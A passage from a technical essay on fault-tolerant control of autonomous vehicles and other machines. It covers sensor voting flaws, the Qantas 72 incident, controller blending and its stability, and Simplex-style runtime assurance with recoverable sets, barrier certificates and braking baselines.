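Bozzano and colleagues injected two kinds of fault into the vertical-speed and airspeed sensors. The first was random noise, specified as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where each drop of 10 dB multiplies the noise variance by ten. They took 35 dB as normal operation. The second, a ramp-down, reduced the reading steadily towards zero, by 0.1 percent of a reference value every second in the slow version and 1 percent in the fast version.

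The simulated autopilot then received a command to climb at 2.5 m/s. It had to settle to within 5 percent of the commanded change in 10 s, overshoot by no more than 10 percent, and go from 10 to 90 percent of the change within 6 s. The results with single sensors were as follows.

| Fault, single sensors | Settling and lasting accuracy | Overshoot | Rise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 35 dB | met | met | met |
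| Noise at 25 dB | violated | met | met |
| Noise at 15 dB or worse | violated | violated | met |
| Slow ramp-down | violated | met | met |
| Fast ramp-down of either sensor | violated | met | violated |

The rise-time requirement was still met under heavy noise only because the noisy response crossed the 90 percent line early, so meeting it is weak evidence of good control. Ordinary simulation and testing with cases generated by a model checker gave the same pass-or-fail result in every case.

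With tripled sensors, the autopilot met all requirements when one sensor in each of the two groups was faulty, both under noise at 25 dB and under the slow ramp-down. Bozzano and colleagues' tables include no runs with two or three faulty sensors in a group, but they expect the fault to get past the vote in those cases. Two sensors that ramp down at the same rate would outvote the healthy one.

The voter's formula covers the cases where all pairs of readings agree, none agree or exactly one agrees, but it gives no output when two pairs agree. With a tolerance of 1, this happens for readings of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, because the second reading agrees with both of the others, which differ by 1.6. These tests could not produce this case because the study's fault model assumes that a healthy sensor returns the true value exactly. The two healthy readings in a group are therefore identical, and a faulty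 third reading agrees with both or neither.

Real sensors and controllers are noisy, and a slow drift leads into the gap. If two healthy controllers command 2.0 and 2.4 degrees while the third drifts upwards from 2.4, all three pairs agree until the third reaches 3.0, and the voter applies the mean. Above 3.4, only the healthy pair agrees and the voter applies 2.2. Between 3.0 and 3.4, two pairs agree and the formula does not apply. At 0.1 degrees per second, the drift stays in that interval for 4 s, or 80 control periods, and the car's behaviour depends on whatever the programmer wrote for the missing case. Applying the median there would close the gap, since the middle command agrees with both of the others.

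The rule for complete disagreement is also questionable in a system that has a baseline. If the commands were 2.0, 3.5 and 14.0 degrees, no two would agree and the voter would output the mean, 6.5 degrees. Bozzano and colleagues describe this fallback as graceful degradation, but the mean is the rule most affected by an outlier. The median would give 3.5 degrees, and disagreement this large can also trigger a failover.

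### Qantas flight 72

Voters often also have timing rules, for example to ignore a brief glitch, and these can let a fault through even when two of three inputs are healthy. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply flight data to other systems, began to output intermittent false values. These spikes affected all flight parameters, according to *In-flight upset* (2011) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

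FlightGlobal reports that the computers checked the three units' angle-of-attack values for consistency and, if they found a significant deviation, held the most recent valid value for 1.2 s. This worked well against a single spike but failed when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 s apart. With that spacing, a new spike could arrive just as the hold ended and the computer returned to live data.

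Taking the median of the three values would have rejected every spike, regardless of timing, as long as the other two units were healthy. The flaw was therefore in the logic around the comparison, and adding a fourth unit might not have fixed it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, it "is not affected by incorrect data from any one" of the three units.

The investigation never established what triggered the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so ordinary operation is a very poor test of a voter's timing. If the voter in the invented car holds its last good command for a fixed time, engineers should inject pairs of spikes separated by just under, exactly and just over that time.

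### When two good plans average to a bad one

Controllers can differ without any of them being wrong, whereas if three sensors give different values for the same angle of attack, at least two of them are wrong. Suppose an obstacle blocks the hypothetical car's lane. One controller commands −12 degrees to pass it on the left, another commands 12 degrees to pass it on the right, and the third misses the obstacle and commands 0.5 degrees. The table applies each rule to these commands and to the earlier ones.

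| Rule | 2.0, 2.4 and 14.0 degrees | −12, 0.5 and 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Median | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of an agreeing pair, tolerance 1 degree | 2.2 | no pair agrees |
| Weighted average, weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 5.1 | −2.9 |

The mean and the median both steer the car into the obstacle, as would the ROSACE voter, which takes the mean when no pair agrees. The weighted average swerves too little. If the car has to move 2 m sideways to get past, a command of 12 degrees moves it that far in about 1.3 s, while the weighted average's −2.9 degrees moves it only 0.5 m in that time.

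All these rules rely on the assumption that any command between two good commands is also good. This is usually true for staying in a lane, where the controllers all steer toward the same line, but it is false when the good commands fall into separate groups with bad commands between them.

When controllers output more than one command, taking the median of each command separately can fail even if every controller is right. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. One controller commands a left swerve at 15 m/s, another commands a right swerve at 15 m/s, and the third commands braking to a stop in a straight line. The median steering command is straight ahead and the median speed is 15 m/s, so the car drives into the obstacle, which no controller proposed. One remedy is to vote on the manoeuvre first and then combine only the commands of controllers that output the winning one. That vote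 has no winner in this example because each controller output a different manoeuvre.

### One proposes, one checks, one replaces

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses three subsystems in a design it calls primary-guardian-fallback. Its introductory example is a yes-or-no decision, whether to brake, with the camera as the primary, the radar as the guardian and the laser scanner as the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, it follows the laser scanner. Because there are only two possible answers, the laser scanner must agree with one of the other two, so the result is the same as a majority vote.

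The shape of the lane ahead isn't limited to two possible answers, so there may be no majority. Mobileye's general rule therefore gives the guardian a different task. The primary predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The system uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if not, and never averages the two.

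Mobileye states that if each subsystem fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is of the order of ε². There are three ways for the result to be wrong:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian wrongly accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian correctly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
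- The primary is right, but the guardian wrongly rejects it and the fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, which is also the failure probability of a majority vote among three independent controllers. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.0003. The design thus keeps the benefit of a majority vote for decisions that have no natural majority. This matters to Mobileye because its safety concept, according to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, requires the average time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers.

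In the invented car, the design would avoid the averaging problem. The primary proposes −12 degrees, the guardian checks that the path on the left is clear, and the car carries out the whole manoeuvre. A guardian can also be simpler than a planner, because checking that one path is clear is easier than finding the best one. This use goes beyond Mobileye's example, which is about locating the lane, not steering.

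The ε² result is calculated, not measured, and correlated errors weaken it as they weaken a vote, for example when the primary and the guardian share a camera. The fallback also needs regular testing, because the system rarely uses it and nothing checks its output when it takes over. Without testing, it could be broken for months before anyone found out.

### Blending a learned controller with a classical one

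All of these rules can make the command jump when the voter or the guardian changes its choice, and in some machines the jump itself does harm. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a pacemaker that switches between two controllers and suddenly raises the heart rate from 65 to 120 beats per minute, which can make the patient dizzy. They proposed blending the two controllers' commands so that control shifts gradually, and tested this on DeepNNCar, their one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car.

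They had trained its steering network on 6,000 images. The classical controller looked for lane lines in the view from the same camera. If it found both lines, it steered straight ahead. If it found only the left line, it steered 30 degrees right, and if only the right line, 30 degrees left. If it found neither, it stopped the car. It labelled 89.6 percent of 3,000 test images correctly. The steering command was

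steering = W_L × (network's command) + W_C × (classical command), with W_L + W_C = 1.

Ramakrishna and colleagues learned the weights with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. Here, the state consisted of the weights, the speed and the two steering commands. An action raised, lowered or kept the network's weight, in steps of 0.05, and did the same for the speed, which gives nine combinations. The reward was

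r = v(1 − t),

where v is the speed and t measures how far the car is from the centre of the track. The program set t to 0 if the camera showed both lane lines, to ½ if it showed one, and to a large value if it showed none. After each step, it updated the table by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α = 0.1 sets how fast the entries change. The discount factor γ was 0.4, so a reward three steps ahead counted for only 6 percent as much as an immediate one.

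This reward trades safety for speed, because a car at 0.6 m/s with one lane line in view earns as much as a car at 0.3 m/s with both in view. The lane detector supplied the classical steering command and the value of t, so when it misread an image, both the steering and the reward were wrong.

The learned weights changed little along the track. The network had a weight of 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near curves and 0.80 in them, and the classical controller had the remainder. For comparison, Ramakrishna and colleagues also hand-tuned a fixed blend, with 0.80 for the network and 0.20 for the classical controller. They used it only when the two commands differed by more than a threshold, and then they also slowed the car.

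Each controller drove ten laps, and a person counted how often the car left the track. In the curves, the network typically left it 3 times at speeds up to 0.45 m/s, and the classical controller once at speeds up to 0.35 m/s. At 0.65 m/s, the network left it 8 times, the classical controller 10 times, and the blend with learned weights 3 times. The blend's usual speed was about 0.4 m/s, slightly above that of either controller alone.

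The blend's advantage rests on only 11 departures from the track. If the network and the blend were equally likely to leave the track, the split would be at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23 percent of the time. The counts also come from the track on which the program had learned its weights. The small tarpaulin tracks had few left turns, so many combinations of steering commands never occurred in training and the program learned no weights for them. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that unexplored states caused some departures until they added more training runs.

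Running both controllers on the car's small computer also raised the average computing time per command, from about 80 ms for one controller to 120 ms with fixed weights and 130 ms with learned weights. Ramakrishna and colleagues estimated that the car had to act within 0.09 m of travel to get round a curve. In principle, it could do so at up to 1.1 m/s with 80 ms per command, but only up to 0.7 m/s with 130 ms. The invented car sends a command every 50 ms, so a blend this slow would miss every deadline.

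Ramakrishna and colleagues limit the method to soft constraints, which a system may violate with a penalty. This limit makes sense because a controller with a fifth of the weight can improve a slightly wrong command but cannot override a badly wrong one. For example, suppose the network fails in a right-hand curve and commands 30 degrees left, while the classical controller correctly commands 30 degrees right. With weights of 0.80 for the network and 0.20 for the classical controller, the car steers 18 degrees left. The classical controller was also an unreliable baseline in this experiment, because above 0.35 m/s it was more likely than the network to leave the track.

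### Why a blend needs its own stability proof

If engineers have proved that each of two controllers brings the plant back to its target, it may seem that any mixture of them must do so too. It need not. Take a plant whose state has two variables, and suppose that under each controller the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one. Such a loop is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix has magnitude below 1. Let the two closed loops be

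A₁ = [[0.5, 3], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [3, 0.5]].

Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so both are stable. If the plant is linear, applying the average of the two commands gives the average of the two matrices:

½A₁ + ½A₂ = [[0.5, 1.5], [1.5, 0.5]].

Its eigenvalues are 2 and −1. If both variables start at 1, both are 2 after one control period and 4 after two. At 20 Hz, they grow by a factor of more than a thousand in half a second.

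The matrices show how this happens. Under the first controller, the second variable temporarily pushes the first one up, but the first has no effect on the second. The second variable dies away, and then the first does too. Under the second controller, the variables swap roles. Averaging the controllers makes each variable push the other, so the disturbance reinforces itself.

Unequal weights make the blend stable only if the smaller weight is below about 0.03. With weight w on the first loop, the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 3√(w(1 − w)). DeepNNCar's weights for curves, 0.80 and 0.20, would give a largest eigenvalue of 1.7, and its weights for straights, 0.95 and 0.05, would give 1.15, so the blend would be unstable in both cases.

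The example requires a plant with two inputs, such as steering and drive. For a linear plant with one input and two state variables, any average of two stabilising feedback gains is also stabilising. This is not always true with three or more state variables, and a realistic model of a car has more than two.

*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) proves that a fixed weighted average of a model-based controller and a second controller can be unstable even if both are stabilising. This can happen even when the second controller is simple, and the result is even less certain when it is a deep neural network. Conditions that would rule out the problem often fail or are hard to verify, so the paper's goal is to find another way to keep the system stable when the learned controller is wrong, without losing much performance when it is right.

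This cannot happen in linear loops like these if a single norm, a measure of the state's distance from the target, shrinks at every step under both controllers. The norm then also shrinks under any weighted average of the two, even if the weights change from step to step, because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. The two matrices above have no such norm. The condition is of limited use for a learned controller, since nobody has verified how its commands affect the state.

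Jäger and colleagues also object to designs in which the baseline's weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches a safety limit. They accept that the commands are smoother than with a sudden switch, but the two controllers can cancel each other out or hold the plant at a point that neither was aiming for. They cancel out in the obstacle example, because a gradual handover from a controller that commands 12 degrees to one that commands −12 has to pass through 0, where the car is steering straight at the obstacle. To make the proof work across all states, the designer may also have to bring in the baseline earlier than necessary, which would reduce performance. Jäger and colleagues are arguing for their own switching design and tested no blended controller against it, but the objections follow from the mathematics.

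The weighting formula has been attributed to Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020), but *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* uses "blending" to mean learning when to switch between a safe controller and a high-performing one. Only one controller acts at a time, so the paper's results are not evidence for averaging commands.

A blend is easier to defend if the learned controller can make only a small correction to the baseline's command. In the invented car, a correction of up to 1 degree either way could add at most 0.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The baseline's designer could treat that as a disturbance, like a crosswind, and prove that the baseline keeps the car in its lane whatever the correction. But the learned controller could then do little more than fine-tune the steering, and could not swerve round an obstacle.

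## Building the baseline and finding where it can still recover

A learned controller that has to swerve round obstacles needs full control of the steering, so the system needs a baseline that can take full control back. A suitable baseline is simple enough to verify, does not depend on the part that has failed, and can act from whatever position and speed the vehicle has at takeover.

Simple formulas are easier to verify. Jäger and colleagues gave their sidewalk robot a baseline that steers towards a point further along the path. In the standard version of this rule, the distance to that point and the robot's speed depend on each other. This mutual dependence widens the ranges computed by a verifier that tracks possible values, so Jäger and colleagues made the distance depend on the curvature of the path instead.

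It is easy to overlook whether the baseline is independent of the learned controller. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues guard a neural network that controls the voltage of a solar inverter in a microgrid, a small power grid with its own generators. Their baseline is a droop controller, a classical proportional controller that settles the voltage in 116 ms on average, compared with 84 ms for the neural network. Bad training can't affect the baseline, but both controllers read the same two current measurements, so a faulty current sensor can give both of them wrong inputs. The invented car's baseline avoids this by reading a separate sensor.

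### Why failover must happen inside the recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the baseline can keep the system safe from then on. For the invented car, suppose it is e metres to the right of the lane centre on a straight road and drifting right at w metres per second. The baseline can push back with at most 2 m/s², so it needs w²/4 metres to stop the drift. It can keep the car within its 0.6 m margin only if

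e + w²/4 ≤ 0.6.

The same condition applies to the left. At the lane centre, the fastest recoverable drift is 1.55 m/s, or a heading error of 4.4 degrees at 20 m/s.

If the car drifts at 1.2 m/s, the baseline needs 0.36 m to recover and must take over before the car is 0.24 m from the centre. Starting from the centre, the car passes that point after 0.2 s, or four control periods, and reaches the edge of its margin after 0.5 s. For the 0.3 s in between, the car is still in its lane, but no steering command can keep it there. A decision module that only checked whether the car was in its lane would therefore fail over too late. Any delay in detecting the failure also uses up part of the first 0.2 s.

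The set also depends on the road. Following a bend with a radius of 400 m takes 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which leaves 1 m/s² to stop an outward drift. The fastest recoverable outward drift from the centre falls to 1.10 m/s.

### A Lyapunov level set

The formula above is exact only because the car model is so simple. For most plants, engineers settle for a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. One way to find such a set is with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its target and always decreases under the baseline. If the plant starts in the region where the function is below some value c, it stays in that region.

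Suppose the baseline commands a sideways acceleration of u = −4e − 4w. One Lyapunov function for the resulting loop is

V = 8e² + 2ew + w².

Since e changes at the rate w, and w at the rate u, V changes at the rate −8e² − 6w². That is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse, and the designer wants the largest ellipse that respects two limits:

- The largest e in the ellipse is √(c/7). Keeping it below 0.6 m requires c ≤ 2.52.
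- The largest command in the ellipse is 4√c. Keeping it below 2 m/s² requires c ≤ 0.25.

The steering limit is the stricter one. With c = 0.25, the ellipse guarantees recovery from a drift of up to 0.5 m/s at the lane centre and covers about 8 percent of the area of the exact set. A designer who forgot the steering limit would use c = 2.52 and conclude that the baseline could recover from a drift of 1.59 m/s. Stopping that drift takes 0.63 m, so no controller with this steering could recover from it.

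A small set is safe but makes the system fail over long before it has to. The set here is smaller than it could be, partly because the gentle baseline never uses its full steering inside the ellipse and partly because of the ellipse's shape. The set usually shrinks further if a single Lyapunov function has to cover every road and load, as Jäger and colleagues point out, because it must then hold in the worst combination of conditions.

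### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall from positive to negative while the baseline is in control. While h is positive, it may decrease, but only at a rate that falls to zero as h approaches zero. The states where h is positive are therefore recoverable, and they don't have to form an ellipse.

For rightward drift in the invented car, the spare distance h = 0.6 − e − w²/4 works as a barrier. When the baseline steers left as hard as it can, the remaining distance (0.6 − e) shrinks exactly as fast as the distance needed to stop the drift (w²/4), so h stays constant until the drift stops.

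Before letting the learned controller's command through, the decision module has to predict what h would be at the end of the next control period. Damare and colleagues do this with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value from its current value and rates of change. The module subtracts the largest error the expansion could have and switches to the baseline if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state is so close to the limits of its normal range that the error bound might not hold.

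Suppose the car is drifting right at 1.2 m/s and the learned controller wrongly commands 2 m/s² further to the right. In the 50 ms before the next check, h falls by 0.125 m. The decision module must therefore switch once the car is 0.115 m from the lane centre, although the baseline could still recover from 0.24 m.

Damare and colleagues built one barrier by using an optimisation program to expand a Lyapunov level set, and another by training a neural network and verifying it with a solver. They tested both with a controller that kept raising the voltage until it broke the safety limit, which was 3 percent above the reference. Without protection, this took 130.2 control periods on average. The first barrier triggered a switch after 127.4 periods and the second after 128.1, about 9 ms and 7 ms before the violation. They also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would mislead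 the network and found five. All five caused a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the baseline available.

These margins are tight, but the plant model contained no noise, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty to future work. A real inverter would need larger margins.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes which states a plant can get to from which others. One version works backwards from the unsafe states. It gives each state x the value

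V(x) = the smallest value of l along the path from x,

where l is the distance to the nearest unsafe state and is negative inside the unsafe region. States with V ≤ 0 lead to harm. If the baseline is steering, the remaining states are recoverable, provided the calculation looks far enough ahead.

The traditional method computes V at every point of a grid. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a neural network to approximate V instead. They studied TaxiNet, a system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. With three state variables and two more for the time of day and the weather, their method took about 15 hours, compared with 19 hours for a grid. They estimated that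 simulating a million separate journeys would take 70 days.

Their calculation shows where the learned controller fails, which isn't the same as where a baseline can recover. The network's answer is also approximate, so a designer would have to check it before using it to decide when to fail over.

Another version works forwards from a small cell of states, computing every state the plant could reach from there under the baseline. The true set is often curved, so the program has to enclose it in a shape it can handle, which takes in extra states. This excess builds up from step to step, which engineers call the wrapping effect, and if the enclosure grows too large, it includes an unsafe state that the plant could never reach.

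Jäger and colleagues limit this by doing the work in two stages before the robot runs. They first find a small ellipse around the path in which the baseline provably converges. They then take cells from the rest of the state space and check whether every trajectory from a cell stays within the 1 m limit and enters the ellipse. The program adds each cell that passes to the recoverable set, and splits each cell that fails and checks the pieces. This took about 100 minutes for each baseline on a laptop. On the robot, the decision module only had to look up the result, which took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst in a 50 ms control period.

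### Switching among several baselines

Two baselines can recover from more states than either can alone. Jäger and colleagues searched 24 settings of their steering rule and kept two, a slow baseline that aims for 1.0 m/s and a fast one that aims for 1.5 m/s. They computed a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and treats a state as recoverable only if it is recoverable for every curvature the robot may meet during the recovery.

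The decision module accepts a learned command if at least one of the two baselines could recover from the state the command leads to. If neither could, the module fails over to the baseline that passed this check for the previous command. It may later switch to the faster baseline, once the robot is in a state from which that baseline can recover.

They tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of each arrangement. They used a copy of their own steering rule in place of the learned controller and injected a fault that reversed its turn rate for 3 s.

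| Baselines | Mean sideways error at failover | Largest sideways error at failover | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.8 s |
| Fast only | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.5 s |

With both baselines, the stand-in kept control until the robot was, on average, about 3 cm further from its path than with the slow baseline alone. This gain is small, and it came with larger errors on the physical robot. When the decision module looked 10 control periods ahead, the robot stayed within 1 m of its path in every intervention with either baseline alone, but went further in 3 of 43 with both, with a largest error of 1.11 m. Jäger and colleagues traced these violations to direct switches to the fast baseline during a recovery.

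Looking 15 periods ahead removed the violations but made the system fail over earlier, which offset some of the second baseline's benefit. In a final test of a learned controller on an urban track, with a 12-period look-ahead, the error stayed below 0.42 m in three runs. That test included no injected faults, and the system switched to a baseline only about once per run. A second baseline therefore seems worth adding only if the plant model is accurate enough to support the extra handovers.

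### Checking each plan instead of the baseline

All of these methods require a baseline that someone has verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under software control.) Their baseline can be another neural network, and it can be wrong, because the decision module checks every plan before relying on it. In each control period, the system takes these steps:

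1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety after that command.
3. The decision module predicts where the whole sequence would take the machine. If every state is safe, and stays safe when the last command repeats forever, it stores the sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the decision module keeps the rest.

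In the invented car, an accepted sequence would begin with the learned steering command, continue with 5 s of braking in the lane, and end by holding the brakes. If the next plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the car starts the braking it has already stored.

In the safety proof, the system starts with a safe sequence of commands. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still safe, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence. The machine therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the two controllers do. With a bad baseline, the system interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary but is still safe.

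The proof depends on a correct decision module, which in turn needs an accurate model of the plant. Another weakness is that the stored commands don't respond to new measurements. If the invented car's stored steering were wrong by 1 degree throughout the 50 m of braking, the car would end up 0.63 m to one side, just outside its margin. The check must therefore cover every disturbance and measurement error that could occur during the stop. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or small disturbances, Mehmood and colleagues computed the possible states in about 2 ms.

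They tested the design on robots that had to cross a circle without touching. In a run with seven robots, the baseline produced a plan in which two paths crossed, and the stored sequence brought them all to safety. In a run with twelve, the decision module rejected ten plans. Every robot still reached its target, and the smallest gap between any two was 1.724 units, just over the required 1.7.

The other case study used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The baseline was a set of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues required a separation of 1,500 ft.

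| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes.

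The predictions used the same equations as the simulated machines. Jäger and colleagues' one-period check also worked under that condition, but it later failed on a real robot. Computing time could also be a problem. The F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could predict only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

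### A braking baseline has to see the obstacle

For an obstacle in the lane, recovery means stopping in time. If the baseline starts braking after a delay of t seconds, a car at speed v with braking a needs

d = vt + v²/(2a).

Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², the hypothetical car needs 50 m to stop with no delay, 53 m with a 0.15 s delay, and 60 m with a 0.5 s delay. The baseline can stop in time only if it detects an obstacle at least that far away, so it needs its own perception. If it used the learned detector, neither controller would detect an obstacle that the detector missed.

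*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions involving automated driving with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The paper's baseline therefore detects occupied space without classifying what occupies it, which is enough to avoid a collision. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath.

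The baseline uses an existing algorithm that groups laser-scanner points into obstacles by their geometry. They analysed the algorithm and derived a detectability bound: under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. No comparable bound exists for a large neural network. Together with the stopping distance, the bound gives a speed limit. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m in the invented car.

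| Lowest obstacle to detect | Guaranteed detection distance | Speed limit, 0.15 s delay | Speed limit, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 20 m | 12.1 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 40 m | 17.3 m/s | 16.0 m/s |
| 0.63 m | 53 m | 20.0 m/s | 18.7 m/s |

With these values, the car may drive at 20 m/s only if everything it could hit is at least 0.63 m high. A designer who wants protection from a 0.3 m box has to slow the car to about 12 m/s or fit a better scanner. The learned detector may well see the box from further away, but the guarantee can't depend on that.

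The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, which leaves out oncoming traffic and a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also holds only if the laser scanner and the brakes work and data arrives on time.

### When the baseline may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex can only brake to a stop, and it treats any missed obstacle near the vehicle's path as a threat, even one in the next lane. In Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues let the learned system and the baseline exchange information to reduce unnecessary stops.

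In one approach, when a plan would break a limit, the baseline reports which limit to the learned planner, which then generates another plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the baseline brakes. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every plan still has to pass the same check.

The baseline uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally rule out using unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the learned function is independent of the detector whose mistakes the baseline should catch, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They rule out functions that feed into the detector because a fault in one could disable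 both the detector and the baseline.

The proof covers cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the added link increases the risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the baseline. The probability of unsafe driving is then

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no baseline
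- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. The increase isn't marginal with these values, though Bansal and colleagues describe it that way.

How often both functions fail together therefore matters a great deal, and their definition of independence doesn't show how often that happens. Two functions can count as independent even if they read the same camera and laser scanner, and in the main experiment both were outputs of a single neural network. Low sun or an unfamiliar road could plausibly make that network misplace the lane and miss the obstacle at the same time. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, which is true of a car that drifts out of its lane. But an otherwise harmless lane error could also stop the baseline from braking.

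The experiments replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so the learned system drove as if it had missed the obstacle. Each design had ten runs per scenario. With an obstacle in its own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex crashed. With an obstacle in the next lane, nothing crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run because it kept stopping. Using the learned lane estimate raised this to seven. The learned system alone finished all ten, averaging 10.5 s, compared with about 15 s for the other two.

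Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning link separately, in another simulator, because the first network couldn't accept limits on its plans. The car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The evidence for fewer unnecessary stops is good for these scenarios, but no test has run both links together or included a lane error. The main tests also took laser measurements only twice a second. In the invented car, waiting for the next measurement could delay braking by up to 0.5 s, which would add up to 10 m to the stopping distance.

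### Extra sensors, lower speed and classical driving stacks

TaxiNet illustrates two older and simpler fallbacks, using an extra sensor and reducing speed. Chakraborty and colleagues found that on one runway, the network sometimes mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. This happened in the morning but not at night, when the marking was harder to see. The aircraft taxied at 5 m/s, so with a heading error of 10 degrees it moved sideways at 0.87 m/s. Halving the speed would halve the sideways speed and allow more time to respond, but the aircraft would still leave the runway if the network kept following the wrong line. An extra sensor can correct the network's error, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

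Perception Simplex goes further than either, because its separate sensor has a stated bound on what it will detect. TaxiNet's fallbacks depended on a trained detector to flag the failure first.

Another option is a complete classical driving stack, with hand-written software for perception, planning and control. In 2026, NVIDIA described running one beside a learned stack. A classical stack can change lanes or pull over, while a braking baseline can only stop. But it is much harder to verify, because it needs lanes, maps and predictions of other traffic, and its perception may use neural networks. Without a proof of its recoverable set, it is closer to a second unverified controller than to a Simplex baseline. One solution is to add a simple braking baseline as its fallback.

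### Is stopping safe?

Mehmood and colleagues let a plan end in a stop only if the machine is safe when stationary. Their F-16s can't stop, so the aircraft start with a plan to fly in circles, and any new plan must end with them level and moving apart. Designers of cars often assume that stopping is safe, but events in San Francisco have shown two problems with that assumption.

On 2 October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Mehmood and colleagues give steering to the side of the road and stopping there as an example of a safe sequence for an autonomous car. It is safe only if the car knows what is around and underneath it, and a collision can make that knowledge wrong.

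During a power cut in December 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo stalled in the streets. Each car may have been safe where it stood, but stationary cars can block traffic and emergency vehicles. The failures had a common cause, so many cars needed their fallback at the same time. A recoverable set computed for one car doesn't account for this kind of harm unless the designer counts a blocked junction as an unsafe state.

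After a possible collision, the baseline should hold the car still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. If the car loses perception or communication without a collision, the baseline should try to clear the junction before stopping, as long as it has a sensor that can check that the path is clear.

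## Signals that a controller has become unreliable

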